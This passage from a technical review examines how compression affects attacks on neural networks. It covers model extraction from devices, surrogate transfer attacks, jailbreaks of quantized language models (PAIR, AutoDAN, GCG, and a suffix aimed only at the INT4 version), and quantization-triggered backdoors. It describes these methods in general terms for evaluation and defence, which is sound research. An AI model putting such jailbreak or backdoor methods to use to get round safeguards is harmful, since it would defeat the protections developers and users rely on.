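On a microcontroller, an attacker can also measure physical side effects such as power use or electromagnetic emissions. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2023) uses such measurements to attack an 8-bit network that outputs only its final label. The chip's emissions depend on the network's raw scores during the last step, which converts those scores into probabilities.

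The attacker first takes a copy of the device on which they can see the scores, and learns which emissions correspond to which scores. They then record the target's emissions, estimate its scores from them, and use the estimates in the gradient-free ZOO attack. The method doesn't depend on the network's architecture, but it requires such a copy and equipment close to the target.

Recovered scores may help an attacker less than expected. The ZOO attack had access to every score from Costa and Pinto's 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier but had no effect on it.

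Recovering all the weights this way is even harder. *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (2024) reviews such attacks and reports practical limitations, confirmed on a commercial accelerator chip. Copying the model file is much simpler if the product's memory is readable.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Some embedded devices lock their memory and output only a decision, such as whether a person is in view. An attacker can still collect these decisions and train a surrogate on them. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues tested this in *Breaking TinyML*, published in June 2026.

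Their attacker has the device for a few hours, disconnects or bypasses the camera and feeds images straight into the circuit. The label is readable from an output pin. The attack then has four steps:

1. Send 50,000 images and record a label for each.
2. Fine-tune a public network, ResNet-50 or MobileNet, to predict those labels.
3. Run FGSM or PGD on this surrogate, which is in floating point and has ordinary gradients.
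4. Send the altered images to the 8-bit target.

The surrogates agreed with the 8-bit targets on 79.4% to 83.8% of inputs. With a budget of 8/255, these were the drops in accuracy on 1,000 test images, in percentage points:

| Task | Attack | 8-bit target | 32-bit target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 47.30 | 44.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 35.30 | 33.70 |
| Person detection | PGD | 10.40 | 12.10 |
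| Person detection | FGSM | 12.70 | 11.00 |

PGD cut the 8-bit network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.30% to 38.00%. Accuracy on person detection, the task closer to a real camera product, was 73.40% under the more effective attack.

The fidelity figures understate the difference between the two tasks. If the classes are equally common, random guesses would agree with a ten-class model about 10% of the time and with a two-class model about 50% of the time. The CIFAR-10 surrogates therefore closed about 81% of the gap between guessing and perfect agreement, while the person-detection surrogates closed at most 64%. Huckelberry et al. also suggest that it is harder to push an image across a single boundary between two classes.

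The paper's results don't support its conclusion that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware. PGD lowered the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only 2.7 points more than the 32-bit network's, and each accuracy, measured on 1,000 images, is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. On person detection, PGD did slightly more damage to the 32-bit network.

The surrogate attack is about equally effective on both formats, but the effectiveness of the competing attacks varies. The paper takes the figures for the competing attacks from Costa and Pinto. As a result, on CIFAR-10 the surrogate attack beats the score-based attacks at 8 bits but loses to most of them at 32. Gradient masking would produce this pattern. The comparison also favours the surrogate attack because it could change each pixel by about 0.03 of the brightness range, while the pixel-limited Square attack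 could change it by only 0.01.

Attacks made on a surrogate trained by querying the deployed model are also much weaker than attacks made on the original model. AutoAttack images made on Costa and Pinto's 32-bit original lowered the 8-bit version's accuracy far more than images made on such a surrogate, even though the changes to the images were much smaller.

Querying took a modest amount of time, an estimated 0.5 to 3.4 hours for CIFAR-10 depending on the microcontroller, compared with 9.3 to 67.8 hours for the faster version of the Square attack. It is more doubtful that an attacker would have suitable images, since the researchers queried the targets with images from the targets' own training sets and a real attacker would have to gather something similar. An attacker who can open the device and take over its camera connection might find it easier to read the memory chip instead.

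Other extraction methods need less data or fewer assumptions about it. *DivQAT* (Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu, 2025) describes one that uses random public images and two that generate their own images but need millions of queries. At 30 images per second, a million queries takes about nine hours. That is feasible on a device the attacker owns, but the operator of an online service might notice it.

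DivQAT itself is a defence. It trains the quantized network with the loss

$$L = L_{CE} - \alpha D_{KL}\left(f_Q \parallel f_O\right)$$

The first term keeps the quantized network accurate. The second pushes its output probabilities, $f_Q$, away from the original network's, $f_O$, so that an attacker who trains on $f_Q$ learns a distorted version. Khaled and colleagues consider only attackers who see full probabilities. The attack in *Breaking TinyML* uses only labels, which this defence is designed to keep accurate.

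### From one device to all the others

An attacker who extracts a model usually wants to fool someone else's copy. If every customer has the same network, an image that fools the attacker's device should fool the others, provided the image reaches them unchanged and their chips compute the same results. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this a cross-node attack in *Mind Your Boundaries*. In one of their tests without a defence, FGSM succeeded 100% of the time.

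Identical copies of models are common. Agyemang and colleagues found that all 22 models of one file type in iPadOS 26.0.1 were byte-for-byte identical to those in iOS 26.0. Of 100 compiled models for Apple TV, 51 had exact copies in Apple's other firmware.

Zhang and colleagues propose giving each device a slightly different network. They split each row of a layer's weights into a length and a direction, add random noise to the largest entries of the direction, and restore the original length. This lowered ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point. On average, 68.68% of attacks made using one device's network failed on another's.

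That figure counts an attack as successful only if the network gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. Some of the "failed" images may still have caused a different wrong answer, which could be just as harmful to the user.

The defence is also much weaker against an attacker who has the original network. At the strongest noise setting, 89.33% of attacks made on one device failed on the others, but only 45.99% of attacks made on the original network failed on the devices. Geometry helps explain this. If every device has the original weights plus independent noise of size $\sigma$, the original is a distance $\sigma$ from each device, while two devices are about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ apart.

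An attacker can use the same geometry to get closer to the original by averaging the weights from several devices. With $k$ devices, the remaining noise is about $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so four copies would roughly halve it. For an app, getting four copies may take only four downloads. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could infer the original from many devices. A test of the defence should include an attacker who averages only a few copies.

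Getting the input to the victim is often the harder part of an attack. Users gain little from making a plant identification app on their own phone give the wrong name, and a stranger can't easily alter the photographs they take. The threat is more serious when outsiders supply the input, as with messages, shared images, or faces and number plates in front of a camera.

Text messages are a good example because the sender controls every character. Agyemang and colleagues inserted invisible characters between the letters of 20 test messages, and Apple's Indian-English message filter changed its label for 13. The results were identical for the iPhone, iPad and test-device copies. This attack needs no gradients, and it may be unnecessary, since Apple's filters labelled eight or nine of ten unaltered phishing messages as transactional. The researchers checked only the models' labels, not where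 the messages would appear on a phone.

An attack through a camera has to work after printing and at different distances and in different lighting. The Huckelberry team suggest a sticker that hides a car from a parking detector, but they injected their test images digitally. Zhou's and Zhang's teams also tested digital images. All three teams' success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can deliver an exact file, and are probably too high for one who can only change the scene in front of the camera.

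### Attacks on real products

Outsiders have extracted models from products and used them to find inputs that fool those products. In August 2021, Apple announced NeuralHash, a network that turns photographs into short codes so that software can match them against known images of child sexual abuse. Within two weeks, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found a version of it in released copies of iOS and published instructions for converting it to ONNX. Others soon produced pairs of unrelated images with the same code.

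Apple replied that this wasn't the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch false matches. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, so nobody got to test the attack on the finished system. The episode still shows how quickly people can extract a model from a phone once they have a reason to.

In 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber studied Cylance's antivirus program, which ran its model on customers' computers. Adding text from a video game to malicious programs made the antivirus classify most of them as safe. The researchers needed only their own copy of the product to find a trick that worked on other customers' machines.

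The same year, Will Pearce and Nick Landers attacked Proofpoint's email filter through a copy of its classifier. The filter wrote its scores into message headers, so they collected the scores, trained their own model to predict them, and used it to find which words made an email look safer. The public register of software flaws lists the problem as CVE-2019-20634. The filter ran on servers, but a device that displays detailed scores would have the same weakness.

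Researchers and hobbyists carried out all three, so these cases are evidence of what outsiders can do, not of how often criminals do it.

### Which attacker fits which product?

| Product | What an attacker can realistically get | Most relevant attack |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app with an unprotected model | deployed weights and scales, unlimited private queries | direct |
| Phone app with an encrypted model | often the same, by copying it from memory | direct |
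| Model built into a phone's operating system | the same, sometimes from public firmware | direct |
| Phone app that compresses a public model without fine-tuning it | the deployed model and the original | direct, transfer, or one that uses both models |
| Embedded device with readable memory | deployed weights and scales | direct |
| Embedded device with locked memory | labels, during a few hours with one unit | transfer from a surrogate trained on queries |
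| Embedded device with locked memory and a public original | labels and the original weights | transfer from the original |

For most phone products, the realistic attacker has the deployed model but not the original. In many transfer experiments, the attacker instead has the uncompressed network but not the compressed one. That setup fits a locked device running a public model, but it is a poor default for an app that anyone can download and unpack.

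## Which attacker is realistic for language models?

Anyone who owns a phone can try to copy the network stored on it, but most people use large language models over the internet and receive only text. An attacker's access to the weights depends on what the developer has published and on who runs the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights.

| Deployment | Original weights | Deployed weights |
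|---|---|---|
| Users quantize an open-weight model themselves | public | public, or easy to reproduce |
| The developer releases the model already quantized | possibly private | public |
| A company hosts an open-weight model | usually public | private, at a precision the host may not disclose |
| Closed model | private | private |

An attack on a language model is usually a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 8 brightness levels, so these attacks rarely have a perturbation budget. There is also no correct label to compare the output with, so a person, a list of phrases or another model has to judge whether the answer complies with the request. The results below depend heavily on which judge was used.

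### Open models that users quantize themselves

When someone downloads a 16-bit model and quantizes it with standard software, an attacker can easily get the same model by running the same software on the same weights or downloading the same ready-made quantized file. In most of these models, only the weights are rounded, so the attacker can compute gradients without a straight-through estimator.

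People who jailbreak a model on their own laptop pose little new threat, since they could retrain it to stop refusing. The attack matters more when a business builds a chatbot or document assistant on a quantized model and strangers supply the text. An attacker among them may have both the uncompressed and quantized models, be able to query them privately without limit, and be unsure only which quantized version the business chose.

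Some developers now quantize their models before release. NVIDIA's catalogue page *Kimi-K2-Thinking* describes the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, as natively INT4, meaning it uses 4-bit integers. The official weights of the related Kimi K2 are in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, according to *Ventor-QTest* (2026).

If a developer publishes only the low-precision weights, outsiders have no uncompressed original to use as a surrogate. Converting the file to 16 bits doesn't recover the original, because rounding has already discarded the exact weights. Outsiders would naturally attack the published model directly, so a transfer test from the original simulates an attacker inside the company.

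### Hosts that may not disclose their precision

People can't always run a model themselves, even when its weights are open. *Ventor-QTest* points out that the smallest setup for long inputs in Kimi K2's official guide has 16 data-centre GPUs, so many users rent access from a host instead. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 24 hosts offering at least one DeepSeek model in late 2025.

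*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a host can save memory and computing costs by serving an 8-bit quantized version of a model under the original's name, and that customers have trouble checking. A dishonest host might recognize test questions and send those to the original.

Only some hosts disclose the precision of the models they serve. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, labels precision from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floating point, but the list in its *Quantization* page also includes "unknown". *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may serve 8-bit or lower versions without explicitly saying so. Other hosts put the precision in the product name. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosts, penalizes undisclosed differences but accepts those disclosed by a name such as "FP8" or "Turbo".

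An attacker can't tell exactly which model is running even from an accurate precision label. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* that services with the same precision label could differ sharply in accuracy. Across 11 hosts of Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on a short mathematics test ranged from 40% to 75%. Precision is only one possible reason, since hosts also differ in their software and in how long they let a model run. Price was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a typical rank correlation of 0.05.

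### Can outsiders detect quantization?

Customers can compare a host's answers with those of a copy they trust. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send the host 100 ordinary prompts, once each, and generate 100 answers to every prompt on their own copy of the original. They score each answer by how far down the original's list of likely next tokens its tokens fall (a token is a word or piece of a word). They then rank the host's answer among their own:

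$$r_i = \frac{b_i + U_i\, t_i}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trusted answers to prompt $i$, $b_i$ is how many score lower than the host's answer, $t_i$ is how many score the same, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the host runs the same model, so if they cluster, the host is running something else.

To see how well this works, Zhu and colleagues replaced a growing share of a model's answers with answers from a quantized version. The table gives the chance of detection, averaged over every share from none to all:

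| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.642 | 0.132 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.586 | 0.049 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.392 | 0.049 |

The test's threshold allows false alarms 5% of the time, so a score of 0.049 is about what an identical model would get. The test often detects 4-bit versions but is nearly useless for detecting 8-bit ones.

On live services, the test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96.2% of trials at one host and 98.8% at another. It flagged Gemma-2-9B at the first host in only 31.2%. These results show that a service differs from the reference, but not whether quantization is the cause. A rival test flagged one host's Mistral-7B every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21.1%.

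Other audits have the same problem. *DiFR* (2025) compared several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a 16-bit reference and found that some diverged much more than others. It attributes such divergence to either heavy quantization or harmless differences in how the software formats a conversation. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) asked models for random numbers and used the biases in their answers to tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same open-weight model. It attributes this result to real differences in quantization and low-level software, but telling two hosts apart doesn't reveal which one uses fewer bits.

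Developers have started to run their own checks. According to Kimi's developer site, Moonshot found that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and released a public test for comparing them. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a mathematics test whose long answers reveal quantization damage that short benchmarks miss.

An attacker doesn't need to prove statistically that a host has quantized a model, because they can tell whether a jailbreak worked by reading the answer. Someone with the public weights could make several quantized copies, search for a prompt that works on all of them, and then try it on the host. That attacker has the original weights and query access but can only guess at the deployed weights.

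When an 8-bit version is almost indistinguishable from the original, the original is probably a good surrogate for it. But the tests above use ordinary prompts, and differential attacks on image classifiers have shown that two models can agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and still disagree on inputs designed to separate them.

Results against a host can also go out of date. He and colleagues repeated their measurements after 13 and 43 days. The cheapest host that met their standards for accuracy and availability changed in 4 of 17 cases between the first and second rounds, and in 2 of 18 between the second and third. Most changes had practical causes, such as hosts leaving the market or limiting traffic, but some services had quietly become less accurate.

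### Closed models

Outsiders have neither the compressed nor the uncompressed weights of a closed model, so they can't run Zhu and colleagues' test, which needs a trusted local copy. The *compar:IA* team note that they can't even verify whether an answer comes from the language model alone, since the company may process the text before or after the model runs, or route the request elsewhere.

A customer can still compare a reseller's service with the developer's own. Zhang and colleagues' random-number method needs only text from a trusted source, and they tested it on both commercial and open models. But these comparisons can't show whether the developer's service differs from the version its safety team tested, because they use that service as the reference.

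The realistic outside attacker therefore writes prompts and adjusts them based on the answers, or reuses prompts that worked on an open model. Both methods target whichever version is running, so this attacker doesn't need to distinguish the original model from the compressed one. The distinction matters to the developer, the only party that can run the same attacks on both versions. If the developer tests at one precision and serves at another, nobody outside can measure how much the results differ.

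### Safeguards can weaken without an attacker

Compression can make a model comply with harmful requests even when nobody tries to trick it. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in its original 16-bit floating-point format (BF16) and in three quantized versions. They used 300 prompts from each benchmark and had another language model judge the answers.

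Compliance with deceptive requests on DeceptionBench rose from 42.67% in BF16 to 53.67% in INT4. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, compliance rose from 14.67% to 19.00%. If the two runs were independent samples of this size, chance could easily produce gaps of about 8 points on DeceptionBench and 6 on SORRY-Bench, so only the DeceptionBench increase stands out.

Storing weights in fewer bits doesn't always weaken a model's safeguards. Compliance on SORRY-Bench fell to 11.00% under AWQ, a method that usually stores weights in 4 bits and uses sample text to limit the resulting error.

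A broken model can be mistaken for an unsafe one. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, INT4 quantization raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 56.67% to 77.56%, but it also raised the share of incoherent answers, as measured by a test for repeated phrases, from 3.11% to 42%. The two INT4 figures add up to more than 100%, so if they cover the same answers, at least 19% were both repetitive and counted as compliant. The model's score on a programming test also fell from 41.46% to 9.15%.

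von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared quantization, pruning and distillation on two larger models. Their safety score covers fixed jailbreak prompts, refusal of misuse, and the opposite fault of refusing harmless requests. The figures are percentages of the original model's score, so 100% means no loss:

| Original | Compression | Reasoning kept | Safety kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4-bit weights | 87.4% | 98.0% |
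| LLaMA-3.1-8B | GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Wanda, 50% of weights removed | 40.2% | 100.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Minitron-Width, distilled | 61.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AWQ, 4-bit weights | 95.4% | 93.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wanda, 50% of weights removed | 79.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Low-Rank Clone, distilled | 57.3% | 71.9% |

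Across all 17 combinations of compression method and model, the rank correlation between safety and performance was −0.04, so a developer can't infer one from the other. For example, GPTQ lowered Qwen's safety score by 13% but barely affected its reasoning, while Wanda severely damaged LLaMA's reasoning without lowering its safety score.

A high safety score may still hide a loss. A damaged model can fail to give harmful answers because it can't give useful answers to any request. The score also rewards answering harmless requests, so a model that refuses fewer requests of every kind loses points for answering harmful ones but may gain points for answering more of the harmless ones.

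This comparison used the same jailbreak prompts for every version, without adapting them to the compressed models. The scores therefore measure how compression changes behaviour under existing attacks. They are little evidence of how a compressed model would hold up against an attacker who has access to it and keeps trying new prompts.

### Replaying jailbreaks on a quantized model

Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *HarmLevelBench*, tested both kinds of attack. In November 2024, they published results for Vicuna 13B, an older open-weight chatbot, on questions covering seven harmful topics at eight levels of severity, which makes 56 questions. They attacked the original, attacked an AWQ version directly, and replayed the prompts made on the original against AWQ and GPTQ versions. These are success rates as judged by people:

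| Method | Original | AWQ, direct | AWQ, replayed | GPTQ, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 33.9% | 44.6% | 44.6% | 39.3% |
| Role play | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 62.5% |
| PAP | 80.4% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| PAIR | 94.6% | 85.7% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| GCG | 92.9% | 66.1% | 42.9% | 48.2% |

The direct and replayed figures for AWQ are identical in the first three rows, apparently because those methods use the same wording for every target. The other three methods adapt their prompts to a particular model. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request based on the target's answers, AutoDAN evolves prompts over many generations, and GCG uses gradients to choose tokens.

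For these adaptive methods, replayed attacks had a success rate about 20 percentage points lower than direct attacks on the AWQ version. Belkhiter and colleagues accurately describe quantized models as more robust to transferred attacks. But an attacker who can download Vicuna can also download or make the quantized version, and 92.9% of AutoDAN's direct attacks on that version worked.

Part of the loss may arise because a search that stops at its first success can leave a prompt that only just works, much as DeepFool stops at a class boundary. Rerunning the same prompts on the original model, or on a copy with tiny random changes to its weights, would show how many were that fragile. The sample is also small, so PAIR's drop of 19.6 points amounts to 11 questions.

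Without a jailbreak, however, the AWQ version answered more of the plain questions than the original did, 44.6% compared with 33.9%, a difference of six questions. In this experiment, quantization seems to have slightly weakened the ordinary safeguard while making GCG, a sophisticated attack, less effective. A single number for "robustness after quantization" would not show these opposite effects.

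The results also depend on the judge. When GPT decided which answers complied fully, replayed GCG prompts succeeded on 62.5% of questions on the AWQ version, up from 41.1% on the original. Human judges found that the success rate fell from 92.9% to 42.9%, so GPT must have passed at least 11 answers that they rejected. GPT's verdicts on full compliance alone would wrongly suggest that quantization had made the model easier to fool with GCG. For PAIR, replaying weakened the attack by every measure.

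### A prompt aimed only at the quantized version

Agnihotri and colleagues also looked for a language-model counterpart of DIVA, the attack that fools a compressed image classifier but not the original. They wanted a single piece of text that, added to any harmful request, would make the INT4 version of Qwen3-4B comply while the BF16 original refused. The attacker needs only public weights and does not tamper with either model.

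The search needs gradients from both versions. The INT4 model rounds only its weights, so useful gradients exist, but the software that runs it on 4-bit integers can't compute them. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore built a fake-quantized proxy, which stores the rounded weights as BF16 numbers so ordinary training software can compute the gradients.

Agnihotri and colleagues checked that every bit of the proxy's weights matched the real model's after conversion. This is stronger than the usual claim that a surrogate is "close", and it makes the attack effectively white-box. The two programs might still add numbers in a different order and get very slightly different outputs, so the researchers ran all their final tests on the real INT4 model.

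They optimized the text on 24 requests from SORRY-Bench and tested it on 426 others. Two judges scored the answers. One was a language model trained to decide whether an answer essentially fulfils the request, and the other searched for typical refusal phrases and counted an answer without any as compliance.

| Judge | Version | Compliance without the added text | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | BF16 | 35.92% | 32.63% |
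| Language model | INT4 | 44.13% | 46.24% |
| Refusal phrases | BF16 | 38.26% | 44.60% |
| Refusal phrases | INT4 | 46.24% | 80.05% |

According to the language-model judge, the gap between the versions widened from 8.22 to 13.62 points. Most of the increase came from the original refusing more often. The INT4 version complied with only nine more of the 426 requests, a difference that chance could explain. The gap reached 25 points on the 24 requests used in the search, which means much of the effect didn't carry over to new requests.

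The gap is much larger under the phrase-matching judge, at 35.45 points. But at least 144 of the INT4 answers that it counted as compliant didn't fulfil the request according to the other judge. The search rewarded answers that begin by agreeing, and its effect was largely to produce more of them. In a sample of 64 requests, the number of INT4 answers opening with "Sure" rose from 2 to 37. Many of these contained nothing useful to someone with harmful intentions.

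The judges give opposite results even for the original model. Adding the text raises its compliance rate as measured by phrase matching but lowers it as measured by the language-model judge.

Compliance rates scored by a language model are comparable only when the judge and the setup stay the same. The BF16 model's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench was 35.92% in this experiment but 14.67% in the benchmark tests without an attack, which used a different judge, different prompts and a different selection of requests. That 21-point difference is larger than the effect of quantization in either experiment.

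Developers may have more reason to worry about the 8.22 points present before any attack than about the 5.4 points that the optimized text added. An attack can exploit a difference between two versions of a language model, as it can with image classifiers, but on this evidence the effect is far weaker than DIVA's success rates of more than 90%. The evidence comes from one model family and one search, and a longer search that rewarded actually harmful answers might work better.

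### Originals that someone has tampered with

An attacker could also publish an original model that behaves normally until a user quantizes it. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione et al., 2026) distinguishes an insider, who knows which quantization method the user will apply, from an outsider, who has to guess. In one translation model prepared for a particular 8-bit method, the planted errors affected 83.99% of the targeted terms under that method, 46.33% under one 4-bit method and 5.12% under two others. A wrong guess can therefore defeat the attack, but a user who tests only the published original would miss the backdoor even if the guess was right.

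## How should an evaluation of a compressed model be set up and reported?

A useful evaluation starts by identifying the exact model that people use and ends by running every attack input on that model.

### Deciding what to test

Before running any attack, the tester should write down:

- the attacker's goal, such as any wrong answer, one particular wrong answer, or an error that the original model doesn't share
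- the perturbation budget, its norm, and the point in the processing where it applies
- the deployed model, including the compression method, any training after compression, the bit widths of weights and activations, the calibration data, the runtime and the chip
- what the attacker holds, item by item, and what feedback the product gives

Testers can easily forget to state where the budget applies. *AERIAL* alters brain recordings after standardizing them, so its budget of 0.005 has no physical unit, and readers can learn little from it about how strong an interfering signal would have to be. For a language model, the tester should state, instead of a budget, the number of attempts, the length of any added text and the judge used.

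A bit width alone doesn't identify a model. Li et al. (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, trace contradictory findings about quantization to whether, and at what stage, researchers trained the networks for robustness. The runtime also may not use the stated bit width throughout. When *AERIAL* exported an "8-bit" EEGNet to TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running networks, one convolution stayed in 32-bit floating point.

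### Four kinds of attack

1. A direct attack suited to the compression. This usually means ordinary PGD, or PGD on a fake-quantized copy with a straight-through estimator if the network rounds its activations.
2. A transfer attack from the original model. The attack should use its whole budget or aim for high confidence, since barely successful images transfer poorly.
3. A transfer attack from a surrogate that the tester trains independently. This shows how much the original is worth to an attacker. If both surrogates do equally well, the budget may be too large to tell the attackers apart.
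4. A gradient-free attack, preferably one that uses scores and one that uses only labels. Carlini and colleagues recommend this mainly as a test for gradient masking.

The gradient-free check can also fail, as ZOO did on Costa and Pinto's 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier. Running the same attack on the uncompressed model helps interpret the failure. If the attack succeeds there but not on the compressed model, rounding may be blocking the search. If it fails on both, the result gives no information about the effect of compression.

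The tester can compute attacks on a copy of the model but should score them on the real device. *AERIAL* compared simulated 8-bit networks with versions running on a small NVIDIA computer. For ShallowConvNet, accuracy under attack differed by only 0.54 percentage points, but the two versions gave different answers on about 5% of attacked inputs. The simulation therefore gave a good estimate of average accuracy but could not establish which individual attacks succeeded on the device.

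### Reading a source-by-target table

A source-by-target table has a row for each model used to compute an attack and a column for each model tested on the resulting inputs. This table shows *AERIAL*'s accuracies for EEGNet under PGD. The two transfer figures involving the pruned network are calculated from the paper's published transfer efficiencies.

| Attack made on | 32-bit original | 8-bit version | Version with 50% of weights removed |
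|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.4% | 57.4% | 58.4% |
| 32-bit original | 22.8% | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| 8-bit version | 22.9% | 22.6% | – |
| Version with 50% of weights removed | 25.3% | – | 23.6% |

The diagonal cells, where source and target are the same model, are direct attacks, and the other cells are transfer attacks. Each column compares attackers against the same target, and each row compares targets on the same attack inputs. If the targets differ in ordinary accuracy, a comparison along a row also has to account for their accuracies in the row without an attack.

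A direct attacker has the most relevant information, so the diagonal cell should normally be the lowest in its column, as it is in all three columns here. If a transfer attack does clearly better, as on Costa and Pinto's 8-bit classifier, the tester should fix the direct attack before drawing any conclusion about the model.

Leaving out a test can limit the conclusions an evaluation supports. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for text that jailbreaks only the quantized version of a language model, but not for text that jailbreaks only the original. Without the reverse search, it is hard to say whether quantization made the model easier to attack or just changed which attacks work.

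### Combining attacks input by input

Suppose a deployed model classifies 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly without an attack. It still classifies 600 correctly under the direct attack and 650 under the transfer attack, and 540 inputs survive both. The 900 inputs divide as follows:

| | Survives transfer attack | Fooled by transfer attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives direct attack | 540 | 60 | 600 |
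| Fooled by direct attack | 110 | 190 | 300 |
| Total | 650 | 250 | 900 |

An attacker who can use both attacks can choose whichever works on each input, so the accuracy to report against that attacker is 54%, not the 60% left by the stronger attack alone. Together, the attacks succeed on 360 of the 900 inputs that the model originally classified correctly, a success rate of 40%.

For a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, the general formula is

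$$A_{\text{combined}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\ \mathbf{1}\left[C_D(a(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

where $C_D$ is the deployed model and $a(x_i)$ the input that attack $a$ produces. The set should include leaving the input alone, so that an attack can't accidentally correct an existing mistake and improve the score.

Testers can't work out the combined figure from the two averages. The model got 900 of the 1,000 inputs right before the attacks. Anywhere from 350 to 600 of those could have stayed right under both attacks, so the combined figure could be anywhere from 35% to 60%. Testers therefore need to save the outcome for every input under every attack.

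Carlini and colleagues recommend this input-by-input scoring, but note that the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same result. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, notes that two attacks can leave a model with similar accuracy but succeed on different inputs. This seems especially likely with direct and transfer attacks on compressed models, since the two fail for different reasons.

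The 54% figure applies only if the attacker can check which input works, either on a private copy or by trying both inputs on the product. An attacker who has only the original model and gets one attempt is limited to the transfer attack, for which the figure is 65%.

All of these figures apply to a single budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, instead record the smallest successful change that any attack finds for each input, then plot how accuracy falls as the budget grows. They found that AutoAttack rankings of defences depended heavily on the budget. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places when the budget for total change varied.

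A curve is even more useful for a quantized model, because a single test just below a rounding threshold would make the model look much safer than it is.

### Warning signs of a failed attack

The checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in February 2019 includes several tests of whether attack results come in the expected order. For example, an attack that takes many small steps should work better than one that takes a single large step, and allowing a larger change to the image should never make an attack less successful. With no limit on the change, every attack should eventually succeed. If each pixel can change by half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing.

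The checklist wasn't enough to prevent mistakes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) built new attacks for thirteen defences, usually by finding a better loss function and repeating the search as the researchers learned more. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that all thirteen defences appeared after the checklist and that their robustness had been overestimated.

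Pintor and colleagues turned six common failures into automatic checks. Their work and the 2019 checklist suggest these warning signs:

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is exactly zero | rounding, or raw scores that are too large | use a straight-through estimator, or rescale the scores |
| Transfer or gradient-free inputs succeed where the direct attack fails | gradient masking | examine those inputs and repair the direct attack |
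| The loss jumps when the input changes very slightly | randomness or a rough loss surface | average over random variations |
| Doubling the number of steps improves the attack | the attack stopped too early | use more steps or a different step size |
| An unlimited attack fails | the search is stuck in a flat region | change the loss function |
| An earlier step fooled the model but the final image doesn't | the software returned the last image | save the best image found |

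Pintor and colleagues found the last problem in the then-current versions of the PGD code in four popular attack libraries. They also found that AutoAttack returned the original image when it failed on the model it was attacking. In a transfer test, that unaltered image then counts as a failed attack. This probably had little effect on Costa and Pinto's results, because AutoAttack failed on only 7.1% of images on their 32-bit CIFAR-10 classifier.

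Pintor and colleagues judge that an attack stopped too early if its last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. *AERIAL* used a simpler check in a pilot test and found that accuracy under PGD was 37.36% whether the attack ran for 10, 20 or 50 steps. The study also confirmed that PGD was at least as strong as a one-step attack at all four budgets.

Passing every check doesn't prove that a model is robust. Carlini and colleagues describe their list as neither necessary nor sufficient, and tell testers not to follow it mindlessly. The checks can only detect known kinds of failure, and a different attack may still succeed.

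### What makes a comparison unfair

Two attacks are hard to compare if one is allowed to change the input more than the other. This problem weakens the main comparisons in *Breaking TinyML* and in Zhou and colleagues' study. Attacks should also be given the same amount of computation. Scionis and colleagues count every forward and backward pass through the network and give each group of attacks the same total.

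Figures borrowed from another paper may also not be comparable with new results. *Breaking TinyML* describes its models and datasets as the same as Costa and Pinto's. But the 8-bit person detector scored 86.1% without an attack in one study and 91.0% in the other, so the networks or the test images must have differed.

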